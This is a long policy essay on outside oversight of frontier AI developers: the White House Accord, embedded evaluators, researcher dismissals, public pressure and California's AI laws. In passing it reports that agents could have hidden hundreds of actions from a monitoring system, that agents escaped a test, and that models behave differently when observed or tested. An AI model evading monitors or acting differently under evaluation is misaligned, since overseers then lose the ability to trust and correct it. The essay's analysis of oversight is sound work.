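On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text fits on one page. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

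1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
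4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

This design improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which made nobody responsible for checking whether companies kept their word. It sensibly requires someone other than the people running the controls to check them, and then requires a named group of directors to act.

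But the Accord leaves the companies to settle almost everything that would make the third layer effective. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* explains that an auditor checks practices against a stated standard, and that none yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. The signatories plan to meet regularly to write standards and best practices themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise competition-law problems. According to CNBC (2026), how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them and whom they should report to also remain open.

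The Accord does not require anyone to publish the results. The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so a damning report could stay inside the company. The Accord also sets no penalty for a company that skips a layer. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

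The third layer falls short of outside oversight because a developer can choose and replace its auditor. Whether it comes close depends on the contracts each company signs.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its first partner on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will attack Claude models to look for weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years to build capacity for this work.

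Each company will spend its own share of the combined $2bn rather than pay into a fund for independent assessment, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic accepts that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. For now, the client chooses and pays the evaluator, as polluting factories did in Gujarat before the reform.

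On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wanted evaluators that are not owned or governed by frontier AI developers, do no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on the evaluators' findings. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so whether it would meet the condition on other business depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic's products.

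METR's arrangement is much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what the company's own risk assessors have. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as with colleagues. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

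UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Organisations in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

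METR can also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic has removed from a report and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR used this right in its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, so readers know that important evidence is missing and can trust the conclusions a little less.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. It raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August, compared with $13.6m in contributions in all of 2024. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubts METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. His objection deserves an answer because regulatory capture can happen without money changing hands.

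Giving evaluators desks inside the company could make this worse. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, similarly worries about evaluators who go for Friday drinks with the people they assess. But he also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators who keep their distance from the staff will probably miss what the staff know. Rotating the evaluators, as bank supervisors do, might limit friendships while still letting evaluators talk to staff.

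In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork. He contrasts them with the larger teams that examine big banks. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it could not send many more to Anthropic without neglecting other developers.

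Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found in August that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI developer. The effect was small on average, but it suggests that an evaluator who logs in as an employee could see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

### OpenAI's pilot and its four agreements

The first findings by embedded evaluators concerned OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system.

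OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose that it had done so. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They expect later evaluations to be more transparent.

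On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their work focuses on training and internal use, where tests shortly before release can miss problems.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models, training data, code and records of flagged behaviour, for a team of six over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to and can redact supporting evidence |
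| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model saved during training, with records of its behaviour and of the monitoring | Covers a single training run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of the behaviour tests OpenAI runs after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
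| Goodfire | Analyse how models work internally, to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has the most detailed publication terms. It will publish two reports, each setting out its methods, conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can withhold or redact information for security, confidentiality or technical reasons, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that removing supporting evidence could still prevent others from checking how Apollo reached its conclusions.

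The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had ignored a warning that nobody wrote down, Apollo could report the allegation only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects the company and its managers from gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony about its own conduct.

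thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined.

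Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the research teams. This power seems a worse restriction than the short timetable, because the company can use it to keep out the person most likely to find fault.

OpenAI says it designed the rules with the assessors' input to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and independence, and that nobody has yet standardised such arrangements. Developers have some reason for caution. They fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes neither exposed sensitive information. But Anthropic faces the same risks and accepted much broader access.

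OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects longer engagements to follow. It says the agreements support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They may well satisfy the Accord, which requires little.

### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers while it was still negotiating these agreements. On 1 October the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, including in work involving an outside AI evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal identified the researchers as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

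Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. In an open letter, the three researchers said Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied being the source for a news article about security concerns at the company, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

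OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the company forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details, saying that employment matters are generally private.

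Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent. On 11 September Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that it allowed him to say so. But he was criticising his employer on social media, whereas the dispute is about giving information to an evaluator. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the Wall Street Journal did not assert that the dismissals were connected to the Hugging Face investigation.

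Outsiders cannot tell which side is right without knowing what the three shared, with whom, and what the rules said. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by sharing something that a good investigation needed. Embedded evaluators depend on staff knowing what they can say, so the uncertainty is harmful whichever side is right. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties, CNBC reported.

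OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling employees exactly what they are free to discuss. Its agreement with Apollo does this only narrowly. It authorises particular employees to speak and routes follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. All three dismissed researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

### Whether an evaluator can change a decision

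None of these agreements appears to give an evaluator the power to stop a model. If OpenAI is right about its patches, the pilot there shows that evaluators can still get problems fixed. But security holes are an easy case, because hardly anyone at a company wants to keep them. A company would resist much more if an evaluator found that a profitable model needed three more months of work.

Such a finding might have more effect if it reached the right directors. OpenAI's safety and security committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Its requests for more information had caused other delays, and he said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, finds this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why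 the committee acted. Outside evaluators could give such a committee the independent information that OpenAI's board apparently lacked in 2023, and the committee would receive their reports under the Accord's fourth layer.

Evaluators can also influence a firm by publishing their findings. In the earlier example of a firm worth $1tn, releasing a model early was worth a net $1bn. The firm would wait if it expected a critical report to cost it more than that in customers, staff or share price. That threshold is only 0.1% of the firm's value, or 0.2% if there is an even chance that the criticism never becomes public. Share prices often move by more than that in a day. Getting investors and customers to notice and understand a technical report is harder, and they are much less likely to do so when the evidence is missing.

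Anthropic declared in November, five days after METR's reports, that it had met its automated-research threshold. METR may have influenced that declaration, but the company might have made it anyway.

Transluce hopes to examine OpenAI's decisions more directly. The two organizations intend to carry out an eight-week assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results inform the decision to release a model. OpenAI could still drop the plan.

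Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei proposed in his November essay that federal law require embedded evaluators. A developer could not then end the arrangement after a critical report, but it could still ignore the report unless the law also gave someone the power to act on it.

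## Public pressure: staff, campaigners and voters

An evaluator's report changes what a developer does only if someone who reads it has power over the company. Since 2024, public pressure has helped change employment contracts, a corporate restructuring and one executive's political donations, but none of these was a decision to train or release a model.

### Staff who warn and staff who leave

Researchers can put pressure on a developer because it needs them and they know what goes on inside. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking people who left to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign, and The New York Times reported that he expected to lose about $1.7m in equity. Altman said the clause embarrassed him. Within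 days OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their equity and that it would not enforce the promise.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked developers to stop banning criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked developers not to punish people who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them was legal.

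OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared. That July, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said his company had also been removing such clauses from its severance agreements since 1 June, three days before the letter. Bad publicity and the fear of putting off recruits probably did more than the letter to end these terms. The letter's other requests would have placed a greater burden on the companies, and California later passed a law protecting some of the staff warnings the letter covered.

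In July 2026 AI staff signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which companies also endorsed. Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title. But he cited the break-in at Hugging Face, also in July, and the speed of AI research as his reasons, so the similar titles are weak evidence that the letter influenced him. Endorsing a letter also requires little of a company until somebody asks it to stop a particular training run.

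Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, warning that AI could kill all humans. He left before his shares vested, so, like Kokotajlo, he was willing to lose money over his concerns, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI. This is Wiblin's impression, and he wants Congress to act. The two events also came within two months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much the resignation added.

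Staff had a more measurable success over a political donation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25m to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI regulation, and planned to give another $25m. He dropped the second donation amid what NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes as massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. The pushback may not have been the only reason, since the network was also becoming unpopular with some of its other donors. The employees were objecting to how an executive spent his own money, which he could change without delaying a product.

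When staff resign in protest, the people most worried about safety lose their influence over what happens next. Those who stay are on average less worried, and the company can hire replacements who are less worried still. A few departures can start a public argument, but to stop a release, staff would probably need to threaten to leave in large numbers, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to get Altman back.

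### Customers and investors

Customers can make a developer fix problems they notice, such as an unreliable product or a leak of their own data. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts gains almost nothing if the same model refuses to help someone else make a weapon. Customers also cannot switch away from a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents escaped their test. Large buyers, especially governments, could demand evidence about such models before signing a contract, but ordinary subscribers could not.

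Investors dislike fines, lawsuits and bans, so they can pass pressure from others on to the companies they fund. The November election results rattled those who see data centre construction as a pillar of the AI boom, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. An investor who fears regulation can press the company to behave better so that lawmakers leave it alone, or pay for a campaign against the regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has funded such a campaign as one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

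### Campaigns and report cards

The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring is the best example of outsiders getting a developer to change a major decision. In December 2024, the company said that its nonprofit would give up control of the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to stop the plan. A separate coalition of more than 50 California charities and community groups petitioned their state's attorney general, partly because they feared that the nonprofit would be paid too little for what it gave up. When OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May, it cited what it had heard from civic leaders and its discussions with the two attorneys general.

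The campaigners supplied legal arguments and publicity to officials who, unlike them, could block the deal. Those officials went on to attach safety conditions to the final version. Musk was suing OpenAI over the same question at the time, so nobody can say how much the campaign and the lawsuit each contributed. The campaign lost on an important point when OpenAI removed the limit on how much profit its investors could make. The first coalition had wanted to keep the limit because any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit.

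Campaigners can face legal demands from the companies they criticize. During its litigation with Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on several of its critics, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, who received his at home in August 2025. The company said it wanted to know who was funding them. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great. Legal fees are a much greater burden for a charity with a few staff than for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

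Other campaigners grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded each developer in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, using evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers developers' plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

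Anthropic and OpenAI also came top when other researchers scored the White House commitments and the safety frameworks. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three exercises depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the Institute chose the criteria for grading an industry it is campaigning to slow. Letter grades attract headlines but are less useful for showing a company what to do, since a D can reflect weak safeguards, poor disclosure or a strict reviewer. Meta and xAI agreed to outside auditors nine months after getting their Ds, but by then the White House was asking them to, and the breach had shown the need far more vividly than the grades could.

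### What voters told pollsters

Many of the 2026 polls asked about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported a summer poll in which 63% of voters opposed them, up from 42% in December 2025. Support fell from 33% to 27%, while the share with no opinion fell from 25% to 10%, which suggests that the undecided moved more than supporters did. In the same poll, 63% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 14% were more excited than concerned.

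People's reasons for opposing data centres are mostly local and practical. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists electricity prices, water use and doubts about jobs. Someone worried about their power bill may have no view on whether METR should be able to publish without Anthropic's permission. In June, Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about various subjects. For AI, 48% answered "a lot", compared with 36% for the cost of health care. The sample was not random, so the stated margin of about three points is only a rough guide, and the question did not measure how much voters knew about AI.

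Poll questions about rules are more relevant to oversight. Wiblin says that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development, but he does not name the pollster. Gallup got the same result in spring 2025 with a question about rules for "AI safety and data security". That wording also attracts people who mainly want companies to protect their personal information. Still, the result shows that most people would accept some delay in return for rules, though not how long a delay or who should write the rules.

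### The midterms as evidence

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. They cite an NBC News exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, gives the breakdown, with 23% calling data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% calling them a "major" factor.

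The 56% figure is poor evidence of a mandate for AI safety law. Press accounts disagree on whether voters were judging data centres alone or AI as well, and the question let people call as many issues crucial as they liked. When NBC asked voters in October for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The two figures are compatible, because voters can consider an issue crucial without ranking it first.

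The Democrats had several other advantages. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that the cost of living and the war in Iran had angered voters. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit poll that the election was clearly a referendum on Donald Trump. Reason reports that Democrats who advertised about data centres tended to do worse than those who did not, which gives no support to the idea that the issue won seats. The magazine attributes this to Republicans turning against data centres too, so that the issue no longer separated the parties. Democrats in difficult seats may also have been more willing to advertise on the issue.

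Local ballots are much better evidence, because people voted directly on data centres and Trump was not on the ballot. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures, most of them to restrict data centres, and the industry lost all but one or two, depending on the count. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans were also against having one nearby. Opinion this lopsided gives local politicians a mandate, but only on land and electricity. A developer that cannot build in Ohio can build elsewhere without changing its safeguards, if it has any.

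The strongest evidence of voters' views on AI itself also comes from the NBC exit poll, in which two-thirds of voters said they expect AI to do society more harm than good. Politicians have noticed, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Several Democrats have promised investigations. The newcomers to Congress include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, in California and Colorado. Public opinion seems to have made it safer for lawmakers to regulate AI, but they still have to work out how.

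### Leading the Future

Part of the industry organised against regulation well before the election. Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal rules, and it announced early on that donors had committed $140m. A rival network, Public First, soon formed to support candidates who favour stricter rules. Its funders include Anthropic and Amodei, so it is not a grassroots movement either. The figures below come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

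| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Andreessen, Brockman | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Spent on Alex Bores' primary | $8m against him | $15m for him |

Leading the Future looks far more successful than it was, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the same effect with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Leading the Future put most of its money into likely winners, and most of its candidates in close races lost.

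In the general election, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Estimates of what the network and its allies spent on her range from about $2m to $4.8m, apparently because reporters counted different groups. Otherwise, the AI networks mostly stayed out of close contests in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

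The network's most famous victory was in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. The industry spent $8m against him, but Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, so AI-related spending alone cannot explain the result, and he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Other lawmakers could still conclude that writing an AI bill brings $8m of hostile advertising. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks the purpose was to intimidate them. If so, the attack had a mixed result, because it also mobilised AI safety advocates and angered the OpenAI staff who objected to Brockman's donations.

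Campaign spending has not reliably secured agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2m supporting Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its top beneficiaries, also wants federal guardrails. Still, the network has an easier job than its opponents, because a bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and can be stopped at any one of them. The network had $34m left in late October, and access to a few senators may be more useful to it than a record of backing winning candidates.

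### Whether attention can become law

Public attention tends to fade. Data centres were barely an issue in 2025, and concern that grew in a year could shrink just as quickly, particularly if electricity gets cheaper. Some candidates had stopped talking about data centres before polling day. The reaction to Three Mile Island lasted much longer, but that accident frightened people who lived near reactors. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and many voters would struggle to explain what happened.

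The public also responds to what it can see. People can see a data centre from the road, but they can't see that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, which is a far better reason to want outside evaluators. If voters reward politicians only for reacting to dramatic events, slow problems will get too little attention, and harmless but alarming ones may get too much. Developers would learn to avoid embarrassment, even when that doesn't reduce danger, and might disclose fewer incidents.

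Very few voters can judge technical evidence, such as whether METR was right that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the automated-research threshold. Emerson found that 79% of voters with postgraduate degrees opposed data centres, compared with 37% of those whose education ended at high school, but a postgraduate degree in a subject like history does not prepare someone to assess a risk report.

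A common view is that voters can demand oversight of AI developers without being able to interpret the technical evidence themselves, just as people who cannot interpret a drug trial can insist that somebody competent does so before the drug goes on sale. On this view, public pressure leads legislators to pass a law, and the law sets up an institution that keeps working after public attention has moved on. In the United States, for example, public pressure after Enron's collapse led Congress to create a board that inspects auditors. The board still does this, although most shareholders in the audited companies have never heard of it.

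This is a good answer to the objection about expertise. It is less convincing about timing, because the public mood that gets a law passed also affects what is in it. Wiblin expects that after a worse incident, lawmakers who know little about AI would help write the rules and would need a simple message to win public support for them. He guesses that better-informed groups would unite behind "ban superintelligence". Interfering with AI companies might become popular for its own sake. He therefore wants experts to draft good legislation now, so it is ready when politicians want it. That is sensible, though Leading the Future's donors can also have legislation drafted in advance.

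For now, there is too little political will to pass a federal law. Even if every Democrat in the new Senate supports a bill, it will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by prolonging debate. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin guesses that an override would take another shock at least as large as the last one. The president cannot veto state laws, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

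## California's disclosure law and the lawsuit against OpenAI

States can regulate AI without waiting for Congress or the president, and California is better placed than most to do so because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to take care to prevent disasters, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires developers to publish their plans for preventing disasters and follow them. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, but he based both claims on much older laws.

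### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. According to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), its original text would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. Later amendments replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care. The bill passed comfortably, although technology groups and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice.

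The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, recommending an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener amended his next bill, SB 53, to match the report more closely, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. SB 53 has little in common with Wiener's earlier bill, except that both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
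|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100m of computing to train | Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500m in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, follow a written safety plan, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
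| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks; large developers must give them an anonymous way to report |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1m per violation |

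California retreated sharply on penalties. For a model that took $1bn of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100m for a first violation and $300m for a later one. SB 53 caps penalties at $1m per violation, as the law firm Metaverse Law notes. The firm in the earlier example gained a net $1bn by releasing its model early, so it would have to expect 1,000 maximum fines before waiting made financial sense. The embarrassment of a fine may matter more to a company than the money.

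### Do such rules lag and miss their target?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it for something risky.

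Supporters accepted that size is a crude measure, but a developer knows a model's size before training begins. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it, so a law that covered only dangerous models would need some other way to decide which ones to test. Size can serve this purpose without being dangerous in itself, just as doctors use age to decide whom to screen for disease. The largest models are also the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

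But a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year's progress. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a third of that next year and a 27th after three years. A developer could then match today's frontier models while staying well below the threshold. The law would still cover the most capable models, since leading developers keep using more computation, but it would miss a growing number of models with capabilities that once seemed dangerous enough to cover.

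SB 53 does not solve this problem. It keeps the same threshold and adds a revenue test, so Newsom's objection to the bill he vetoed applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. But covering a developer unnecessarily burdens it less under SB 53, because the developer has to publish some documents but does not have to pay for an audit and is not liable for failing to take care.

Opponents also argued that legislation would fall behind the technology. SB 1047 addressed this sensibly by requiring developers to take reasonable care without listing the methods, a standard courts have applied to new technologies for well over a century. The bill would also have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, although an earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the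 definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. SB 53 is therefore harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, though it is more flexible about what developers do.

Supporters found it hardest to answer objections about open models, which anyone can download. Developers cannot recall the copies or stop other people from removing the safeguards. Critics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, feared that companies would stop releasing open models to avoid lawsuits, which would hurt the academics and small businesses that depend on them. Wiener amended the bill so that developers only had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10m modifying a model would also have taken over responsibility for the new version.

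Those changes dealt with the part of the duty that was impossible to meet, but much of the burden remained. An open developer would still have had to take reasonable care over foreseeable misuse, including by people who cheaply removed the safeguards. That could be expensive, and if a model were dangerous enough, reasonable care might mean not releasing it. Supporters can fairly say that this is what a safety law is for, since a weapon does the same damage whether or not the model that helped to make it was open. The dispute does not arise under SB 53, because an open developer can publish a safety framework as easily as anyone else.

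Li later helped lead the expert group, whose conclusions led to SB 53. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes the bill as emphasizing reporting over punishment.

### How "trust but verify" works

SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but it does not set a safety standard of its own. The analysis gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1bn in damage; the final text also counts serious injuries. Developers must also publish a report on each new model covering its capabilities, intended uses, limitations and risk assessment results (Stanford Law School, *California's Disclosure Gambit*, 2026).

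The attorney general can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or does not publish one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that developers cannot make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks. The state can therefore enforce the kind of promise that companies made voluntarily in Seoul, though each company still decides what to promise.

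*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this approach. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for proof may act too late. The state therefore lets developers design their own precautions for now and requires them to disclose evidence that it can use to write better rules later.

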